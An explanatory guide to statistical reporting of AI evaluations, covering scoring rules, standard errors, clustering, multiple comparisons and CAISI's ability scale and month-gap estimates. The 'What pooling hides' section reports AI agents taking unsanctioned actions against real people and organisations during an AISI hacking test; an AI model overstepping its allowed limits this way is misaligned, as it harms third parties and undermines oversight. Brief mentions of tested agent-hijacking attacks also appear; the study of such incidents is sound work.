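The main table of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 presents several different statistics as percentages. For the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, CAISI reports the share of all available flags that the model captured, and for the science questions in GPQA, the share it answered correctly. In PortBench, a private benchmark, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and its score is the maximum share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI does not say whether it took the maximum over separate attempts or over successive versions within one attempt.

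Readers can compare models along a row because the same rule applies to every model in it. Comparing a model's scores on different benchmarks down a column makes little sense. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 41.7% on PortBench, but this doesn't mean it is twice as good at rewriting programs as at hacking.

A small difference in the scoring rule can change a score greatly. SWE-Bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, and CAISI scores it by counting the test cases a model passes. A model that passed nine of ten test cases for every bug would therefore score 90%. An evaluator who counts only the bugs for which the model passes every test would give it 0%.

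DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking puzzles in CTF Archive Diamond, and CAISI used a statistical model to estimate its score on the whole benchmark as 32%. CAISI marks this entry with two asterisks and explains them under the table. It gives no standard error, although the estimate is surely less certain than the measured scores beside it.

The security tests use other statistics. In one, CAISI tried 31 public methods of hijacking an AI agent and reported how often the most effective one worked on each model. It chose that method on one set of cases and measured its success on another, so a method that did well by chance on the first set gained no advantage on the second. A chart of automated attacks shows the median, across five runs, of the best attack so far in each run, as its caption explains. CAISI's captions and appendix identify most of these statistics well enough,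 but someone who copies the table into a briefing will leave out the explanations.

### What pooling hides

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test of hacking ability. The test consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found 19 such actions in ten of the runs, and its investigation has found no resulting harm in the real world.

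In the pooled results, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action, but that rate describes none of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
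| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If each model counts equally, the mean of the seven rates is 3.4% and the median is zero. The pooled figure is higher than both because Mythos 5 had more than a third of the runs, so it would have changed if AISI had divided the same 122 runs differently among the models. AISI published the split for both models that misbehaved, so readers can see how each contributed to the total.

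Counting actions instead of runs would make the total look worse, and AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The runs were not fully independent either, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The zero for the other five models should also be read with caution, because they had fewer than nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaved in 21% of its runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still have a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without an incident. The results are decent evidence that the five as a group misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 in these conditions, but there are too few runs per model to show this for any one of them.

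The conditions also varied. In some runs, a set-up mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so the mistake does not explain all the misbehaviour, but a single rate for all 122 runs combines faulty and sound set-ups. All the runs also had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

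### Fixing the statistic before the test

With so many defensible statistics to pick from, evaluators have as much reason as trial researchers to name theirs before they see the results.

The International Network considers preregistration best practice, which it defines as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. In AI testing, it wants the experiments and a draft of the results reviewed and approved before work on the new model begins. Drafting the results first is useful because anyone who writes "the models solved __% of tasks on average" before the number is known will soon notice that the sentence needs more detail.

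Internal approval helps the team, but outsiders have to take it on trust. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) therefore has evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. In the design phase, evaluators decide how they will analyse the data and which "estimators" they will produce, a term that covers any main result, from a benchmark score to an estimate of risk. They submit the plan at the end of the planning phase. It can stay private or go only to a trusted outside body, which matters when the tests concern weapons or hacking.

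For AISI's finding about apprentice-level tasks, a short entry could have committed AISI to making ten attempts per task, taking the mean over attempts, weighting every task equally, and reporting a headline score for the best model released by the end of October 2025 alongside the median of all models. The published sentence would then have followed almost directly from the entry: "The best model we tested succeeded on half of its attempts at apprentice-level tasks."

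Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol takes work, and they don't recommend it for very short deadlines, purely exploratory research or routine tests whose methods are already standard. Short deadlines are a serious problem for institutes that get a model shortly before its release. These institutes could register one plan for their regular tests, apply it to each new model and add only the exceptions. There is also little evidence yet on how the protocol works in practice. Of the paper's six worked examples, five apply it retrospectively to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical.

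A time stamp on an analysis plan shows that researchers chose their methods in advance only if it dates from before anyone had seen the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, had a plan on a public repository, the Open Science Framework, and the plan covered even how to fill in missing values. According to the paper's methods section, the plan was time-stamped before the manuscript was released. That is weaker evidence, because researchers can finish an analysis, register it as a plan and publish a month later.

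### When the plan changes

Plans go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a bug in the grading program or a developer withdrawing a model halfway through. Carro and colleagues accept changes if the final report documents and explains them. *Frontier Lag* lists its deviations in a separate section.

A useful note gives the original statistic and the new one, the reason for the change, and whether the evaluator had already seen any results. Where possible, it also gives the score under both rules. For example:

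> We planned to score each task by the mean of ten attempts. The developer withdrew one model after six, so we used the first six attempts for every model. We decided this after seeing the results for two of the seven models. With all ten attempts, the other six models' scores would have differed by at most two points.

The change matters little unless the two rules give noticeably different scores, in which case readers need to know about the difference before they rely on the result.

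Some results come from tests designed for another purpose. AISI's July exercise was meant to compare an old simulated network with a new one, not to measure how often agents attack strangers. AISI also ended the tests because its security team noticed the behaviour, and stopping for that reason can inflate a rate. If the true rate is 10% per run, an evaluator who always stops at the first incident will report an average rate of 26%. The distortion is probably much smaller here, since ten runs had already gone wrong by the time AISI stopped. Still, the 8% is best read as a record of what happened that week. In September, AISI deliberately tested for similar behaviour in simulations and found it more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models.

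## Reporting uncertainty across questions and repeated runs

Once an evaluator has chosen a statistic, readers need to know how much the result might change if somebody repeated the test. That depends on whether the model attempts the same items again or new items of the same kind, which might be easier or harder.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guide to benchmark statistics, published as NIST AI 800-3, is built on the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the fixed items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar items.

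### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test. A company might want to know this if it has collected the 200 questions its customers ask most often. Official comparisons are usually about generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test represents. For example, CAISI uses 285 old puzzles to report on GLM-5.2's hacking ability in general. The score is the same for both targets, but the standard error is different.

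Suppose a model makes K attempts at each of n items. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts that succeed on item i, and p̄ the average of these shares, which is the published score. The standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √[ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (K − 1) ] / n

generalized accuracy: √[ Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for generalized accuracy, and the formula for benchmark accuracy follows from the same reasoning. Results vary between items because some are harder, and within an item because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. Only the variation within items can change the score when an evaluation is repeated on the same items, but both kinds can when it is repeated on new ones.

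Two models could each score 30% on 100 items with five attempts at each. If one solves the same 30 items every time, its benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero, since a repeat would give 30% again, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the other has a 30% chance of solving each item on every attempt, both of its standard errors are about 2 points.

Most benchmarks fall in between. The table is for 100 items and uses the assumption in Miller's paper that the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

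| Attempts per item | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Extra attempts per item soon do little to reduce the error of generalized accuracy, and only more items can bring that error below 2.9 points. An evaluator who makes one attempt per item cannot calculate the error of benchmark accuracy, because the results don't show how much of the variation is between attempts at the same item.

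A common mistake is to treat every answer as a separate observation. Ten attempts at each of 100 items produce 1,000 answers, and the usual formula for 1,000 independent answers gives an error of 1.6 points. This is half the correct error for generalized accuracy and larger than the correct error for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, the usual formula gave intervals for GPQA-Diamond that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, though extra attempts narrowed them. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that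 one model is better at the benchmark's questions without showing that it is better at similar science questions.

CAISI doesn't state which kind of accuracy it estimates in the GLM-5.2 assessment, although it had helped produce NIST AI 800-3 five months earlier. For the hacking puzzles in CTF Archive, readers can infer this from the published errors. They match the simple formula √[p(1 − p)/n] with one result for each of the 285 puzzles, which for GLM-5.2 gives √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 percentage points. This formula treats the puzzles as a sample from a larger population, so the errors describe generalized accuracy.

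### Mixed models and partial pooling

NIST AI 800-3 also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other sciences have used for decades. In a simple version, the chance p that a model succeeds on an item depends on the model's ability a and the item's easiness b:

log[ p/(1 − p) ] = a + b

The analyst assumes that the items' b values follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. In NIST's tests, this method produced scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Item response theory, which CAISI used to place 35 models on one scale, is closely related.

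The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The items have to resemble random draws from the population of interest, which they won't if the benchmark includes only questions that an earlier AI model got wrong. In the simple version, an item that is hard for one AI model must also be relatively hard for the others. Analysts can check some of these assumptions by comparing the statistical model's predictions with the actual results. They should publish the formula and the checks so that readers can tell a precise measurement from an overconfident one.

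Analysts can also use mixed models to study the benchmark itself. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent across attempts, and differences between questions accounted for more of the variation.

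AISI has developed a Bayesian version, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), for data with several layers, such as attempts within items, items within topics and topics within broader domains. AISI designed it partly for agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each plausible value, and updates it with the results. The output is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the statistical model are right.

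HiBayES uses partial pooling to improve estimates from small samples. Suppose a model solves three of four tasks on one topic, and its results elsewhere suggest a success rate of about 40%. If those other results are given the weight of six more tasks, they add 2.4 successes, and the estimate for the topic is (3 + 2.4)/(4 + 6), or 54%, instead of 75%. This adjustment is usually sensible, since four tasks are weak evidence. But a model may really be exceptional at one topic, and partial pooling will then understate its ability, which is a serious drawback if the topic is dangerous. An evaluator who uses the method should also publish the raw counts and show how the estimate changes under another reasonable prior.

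The choice of layers can also change the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because there are more reasoning items, while HiBayES estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. The pooled figure is better described as a different measure, since it weights every item equally and HiBayES weights every domain equally. Luettgau and colleagues treat it as an overestimate.

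### Variation from one run to the next

Evaluators estimating generalized accuracy try to average out variation between runs on the same item, but that variation matters to a customer who will give an agent a job only once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to have evaluators report how much results on each task vary between runs. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can give those tasks to somebody else. This is much harder to do with an agent that has the same average score but fails on different tasks each time.

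The group had developed a measure for this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service. They calculated consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves in four runs out of five counts as 0.36. Consistency was low or modest for every model, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

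An agent that fails at everything is perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because a few lucky or unlucky runs look like consistency. With ten runs it would average 0.1. Evaluators should compare consistency scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

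Other studies show that a stable overall score can hide variation on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 with the same setup gave an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. However, of the 32 scenarios behind the score, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16. Results on long tasks can vary even more. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the model Qwen earned 80% of the credit in one run and 10% in another.

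The total score can also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, using three models in 12 set-ups with ten runs each. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs each version once and announces an improvement of two or three points, the difference may be due only to chance.

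Evaluators sometimes try to remove random variation between runs by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs at that setting, partly because of how the computers divide up the arithmetic. Miller advises against the practice because it changes the model's behaviour, so the scores vary less but no longer measure the behaviour the evaluator set out to study.

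AISI's results on GAIA, one of the benchmarks in the Princeton study, were rather different. Luettgau and colleagues gave models ten attempts per task and found that, on most tasks, a model either passed all ten or failed all ten. Both findings can be right, since the two teams had only one model in common, OpenAI's o1. But evaluators can't assume that a benchmark has a fixed level of noise, so they need repeated runs of the agent in question to measure it.

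### Items that belong together

All the formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so five such questions contain less information than five unrelated ones.

A clustered standard error allows for this. For each cluster c, the evaluator adds up the differences between the items' scores and the overall average, and calls the total D_c. The standard error is then

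√[ Σ D_c² ] / n

The clustered standard error is larger when a model tends to get questions in the same cluster right or wrong together, because their deviations from the average score add up rather than mostly cancel out, as they would if the questions were unrelated. Suppose a benchmark has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model gets every question right on half the passages and every question wrong on the rest. The simple formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, while the clustered formula gives 11, as if there were only 20 questions.

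The correction can matter just as much with real data. Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages.

CAISI's results on ExploitBench probably need the same correction. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% ± 0.9 on the benchmark's 41 tasks, each with 16 flags to capture. CAISI's errors for all four models it tested match a calculation that assumes three attempts per task and treats all 1,968 flag results as independent. This is an inference, because CAISI doesn't state the number of attempts or the formula. But flags in one task mark steps towards the same exploit, and a model that gets stuck early misses most of the later ones. If the scores on the 41 tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error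 for generalized accuracy would be 3.1 points instead of 0.9.

Later the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a second score for GLM-5.2, 24%. Two results with independent errors of 0.9 points typically differ by about 1.3 points, so a gap of 2.6 would be unusual. It would be less surprising if results for flags in the same attempt are correlated. A change in the set-up could also explain the gap, but the later document does not mention the earlier score.

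The two documents also use different error bars for this benchmark, showing one standard error in the GLM-5.2 assessment and 95% confidence intervals in the Kimi K3 assessment. Both captions are clear, but a reader who compares the charts could easily conclude that the later test was only half as precise. An institute can avoid this by using one kind of error bar in all its publications and printing the interval next to the score.

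### Small samples, perfect scores and "never"

The Canadian government published *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the AAIMES Network, the international network of AI institutes. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.

The usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures match a better method that Wilson published in 1927. It includes every true rate that would make 83 correct answers unsurprising, and it uses the standard error that each of those rates would produce. For an observed share p of n items, with z = 1.96, the interval is

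[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 items. The usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The paper recommends Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

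The usual formula fails at scores of 0% and 100%, where it gives an error of zero. For example, CAISI's table reports GPT-5.5's score on 30 mathematics problems as "100.0 ± 0.0", but solving 30 problems doesn't prove that a model will solve every problem of that kind. If each problem counts as one result, Wilson's interval runs from 89% to 100%.

The same problem arises when an evaluator writes that something never happened. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits. If a model refuses at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of this result is

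r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten tasks, r is 26%, so CAISI's finding is compatible with a model that refuses about a quarter of such requests. This is a one-sided 95% bound, and 3/n is a good approximation for larger samples. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model did not take full control of the target program in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, which gives a tighter bound of 7%. A bound of 1% would require 299 tasks without a success.

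These bounds are too low if the tasks are similar, like the ten exploit tasks, which all concern the same browser software. CAISI also found that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. It describes four attacker tasks and three routes of attack but doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the bound. A count such as "no refusals in 10 tasks" takes hardly more space than "never" and lets readers calculate the bound themselves.

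### Whether two models differ

The Canadian guide then considers a second model that scores 87. Its interval, 79% to 92%, overlaps with the first model's, and the guide suggests that there may be no statistical reason to believe that either is better. That is correct here, because even if the second model solved every question the first one did and four more, the two would disagree on only four questions. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, there would be a one in eight chance that all four favored the same model.

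Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is generally too strict a test for a difference between two models. Two independent scores with equal standard errors differ significantly at the 5% level once the gap between them reaches about 2.8 standard errors, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 3.9. The check also doesn't account for both models answering the same questions.

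CTF Archive shows how much this can matter. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% ± 2.7 and Mythos Preview 65.6% ± 2.8, where the ± is one standard error. The 95% intervals, 65.2% to 75.8% and 60.1% to 71.1%, overlap by almost six points. The standard error of the difference is

√[ SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B ]

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across the shared items. If ρ is zero, the 4.9-point difference has an interval from −2.7 to 12.5, so it may be chance. But models tend to find the same puzzles hard, which makes ρ positive and the interval narrower. CAISI doesn't publish ρ. The table gives the result for several assumed values, along with the number of puzzles that only one of the two models would have solved, given one attempt at each.

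| Assumed correlation | Only GPT-5.5 solved | Only Mythos Preview solved | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 puzzles | 55 puzzles | −2.7 to 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 38 | 24 | −0.5 to 10.3 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 18 | 0.1 to 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 6 | 1.5 to 8.3 |

The published scores are the same in every row, but the difference is significant only in some. (At a correlation of 0.6, the result is so close to the threshold that an exact test on the counts, 32 against 18, would just miss significance.) In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. This implies a correlation near 0.5, where the interval just includes zero, so assuming a typical correlation doesn't settle whether the difference is significant.

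CAISI could settle the question by publishing each model's result on each puzzle. If that would reveal too much, it could publish the difference with its paired standard error, or just how many puzzles each model solved that the other did not. Miller recommends publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever a report compares models.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated attempts. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 problems. In Wang's example, two models scoring around 50% need to be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant when each model attempts each problem once and the results are unpaired. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing results averaged over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains may differ for graded essays or safety ratings.

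An evaluator can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, the number is about

7.85 × V / d²

where V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. If two models make one attempt at each item and disagree on 20% of them, it takes about 620 items to detect a difference of 5 points and 1,740 to detect 3. With the 50 disagreements in the 0.6 row, CTF Archive's 285 puzzles would reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. (Miller's own example arrives at 969 items for a 3-point difference, but it uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. The corrected number is 727.)

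A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. HiBayES offers the rule that two models are equivalent if one credible interval lies inside the other. This rule is unsafe because a test can satisfy it just by being imprecise. Suppose one model solves 600 of 1,000 items, with an interval from 57% to 63%, and another solves five of ten, with an interval from 24% to 76%. The first interval lies inside the second, but the second model could easily be 20 points worse. It is safer to set a margin in advance, as drug researchers do, and check that the whole interval for the difference falls within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

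### Many comparisons at once

The main table in CAISI's assessment covers five models and nine benchmarks, which gives ten pairs of models and up to 90 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about four or five of these comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. NIST's test of 22 models allows 231 comparisons on each benchmark.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but with 90 comparisons it will miss many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The evaluator sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no difference, from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.5%, the second below 1%, the third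 below 1.5% and so on. The evaluator reports the last result that meets its limit, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. If the three smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.9% and 1.4% and the rest are above 5%, this method accepts three findings and Bonferroni accepts one.

Either way, the evaluator has to decide which comparisons to include. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. This division is reasonable if the researchers make it before seeing the results. Luettgau and colleagues argue that HiBayES needs no correction because it estimates everything in one model. Partial pooling removes some false findings by pulling extreme results towards the average, but how well it does so depends on the priors and the chosen layers.

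CAISI makes this kind of adjustment in its charts of capability over time, where the shaded 95% band covers the whole trend line at once, but not in its table of scores. The methods are old, and free software implements them. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons and corrects for making many comparisons.

### What the error bars leave out

A standard error covers only the factors that varied in the test or that the formula treats as random. If an evaluator uses one grader and one prompt, the error bar does not include how much the score would change with a different grader or prompt.

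*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses other language models to judge the answers. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models. Differences that involved the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating, and the usual standard errors in Messing's safety and political tests were 53% to 70% too small. Adding items doesn't help, because the same judge rates them all. As items are added, the confidence interval narrows around a value that may be wrong, and it contains the true value less often. Using three judges and three prompts halved the error, at nine times the cost.

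Prompts made much less difference on multiple-choice questions with an answer key, where four wordings gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. But they can matter a great deal elsewhere. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without Z.ai's prompt, while GLM-5.2's standard errors on those benchmarks were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Evaluators who can't try several prompts on everything could try them on a small sample and report the spread.

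Some grading errors push results in one direction, so averaging over more answers won't remove them. Suppose 2 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches both but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The evaluator will report about 12 harmful answers, or 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.1%, well above the true rate of 0.2%. When the rate is this low, people need to check a sample of the grader's decisions, and the evaluator should publish how often they disagreed with the grader. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

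Error bars also don't account for contamination, the leaking of benchmark answers into training data. The Canadian guide recommends keeping some items private and comparing scores on the private and public items. NIST has gone further with a testing programme that keeps its data from developers altogether, according to the July 2026 PYMNTS news story *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

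The private set has to be large enough to distinguish contamination from chance. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 public items and 80% on 50 equally difficult private ones. The interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so there may be no contamination. With the same scores and 500 private items, the interval would be about 5 to 15 points.

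## Combining many benchmarks into one score or a gap in months

A table of nine benchmarks gives nine answers to the question of how far a Chinese model is behind the American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one set of school mathematics problems but solved less than half as many hacking puzzles. To get a single answer, CAISI places every model on a scale of ability and then looks up when American models reached the same point. Both steps need assumptions that don't appear in the headline and can change the answer by several months.

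### CAISI's ability scale

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams, where one table of results shows both which students are strong and which questions are hard. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark items as the questions. In the version that CAISI uses, every model has one ability, a, and every item has one difficulty, d. The chance that the model solves the item is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

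A model has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving it, p/(1 − p), by ten, as in chess Elo ratings. CAISI's charts use this scale, but its appendix gives the same formula in other units.

If two models are 120 points apart, the stronger model has twice the odds of success on every item, because 10^(120/400) is almost exactly 2. Where the weaker model has a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger has a 67% chance (2 to 1). A 90% chance (9 to 1) becomes 95% (18 to 1), and a 1% chance becomes 2%.

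The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* confused odds with probability when it explained 400 points as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task". A 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten. If the weaker model already solves a task half the time, its probability can't rise tenfold, but ten times the odds would raise it to 91%.

The rule about odds also applies only to single items. If a model has a 99% chance of success on the easy half of a benchmark and a 1% chance on the hard half, it scores 50%. A model 400 points stronger would succeed on 99.9% of the easy items and 9% of the hard ones, and score about 55%. A large gap on CAISI's scale can therefore correspond to a small gap on a benchmark.

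A computer estimates every model's ability and every item's difficulty together, by searching for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. As in a network meta-analysis, not every model has to be tested on every benchmark.

When all the models have taken the same items, this version of the theory ranks them exactly as their total scores do. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* treats this as one of the version's distinguishing properties. A model's rank depends only on how many items it solved, or on their total weight if the evaluator weighted them. The fit adds the spacing between models and a way to include models with incomplete results.

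The scale has no natural zero. If CAISI added 500 points to every ability and every difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is 58% more capable in any useful sense, even though its score is 58% higher.

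### From points to months

CAISI draws one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models. Each line includes only frontier models, which are those with greater ability than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. It fits each line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models.

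The shaded area around each line is a Working–Hotelling band. At date x, it extends above and below the line by

√(2F) · s · √[ 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

where n is the number of frontier models, xᵢ their release dates, x̄ the average date and s the typical scatter of the models around the line. F is a tabulated value that depends on n. With ten frontier models, the band is about 30% wider than an ordinary 95% interval for a single date, because it has to cover the whole line. It is also wider at the ends than in the middle, so the line is least certain for the newest models, which are the ones that policymakers ask about.

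The gap in months is the horizontal distance between the two lines. Suppose the American line rises by 50 points a month and the Chinese line by 40, and the Chinese line is now 300 points lower. American models were at the present Chinese level 300/50 = 6 months ago. If the trends continue, Chinese models will reach the present American level in 300/40 = 7.5 months. Official publications report the first figure, but someone who has to protect a network before the best hacking abilities spread needs the second. If the trends continue for a year, the lines will be 420 points apart and the first figure will have grown to 420/50 = 8.4 months.

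An evaluator can also estimate the gap without a trend line, by finding the model with the nearest score and counting the months since its release. Readers are encouraged to do this by CAISI's headline on GLM-5.2, which gives the date of GPT-5.2. The method is simple, but the result depends on when models happened to be released. A slightly lower score may make an older model the nearest match and add two or three months to the gap. The evaluator should also count from the first model that reached the level. If a rival had been just as good three months before GPT-5.2, GLM-5.2 would be nine months behind instead of six.

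In May, CAISI published the ability scores of four models with their intervals. The GLM-5.2 assessment explains the frontier rule and the band, which the May evaluation did not, but it shows the scores only as dots on a chart. Readers who want to calculate the gap have to estimate the scores from the positions of the dots.

### Testing the assumptions

A single scale is a reasonable summary of AI models' abilities, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But it is a poor guide to how two similar models will compare at a particular job. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the hacking puzzles in CTF Archive by 70.5% to 48.4%, but lost to it on the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified by 81.0% to 87.1%. If ability had a single dimension, only chance could produce this reversal. Chance is a poor explanation, because the differences are about 5.5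 and 2.6 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent.

CAISI's formula also assumes that all items are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. The research organisation Epoch AI drops this assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on such scales, Epoch multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope that it estimates for each benchmark. With a slope of 2, a 120-point lead would quadruple the odds, and with a slope of one half it would raise them by only 41%. CAISI's formula also doesn't account for guessing on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, but in the formula the chance of success falls towards zero as items get harder. CAISI chose this formula for its "simplicity and strong predictive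 performance" but published no figures on the performance.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. According to the same essay, other curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would space the models differently, although the broad picture would change little. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another.

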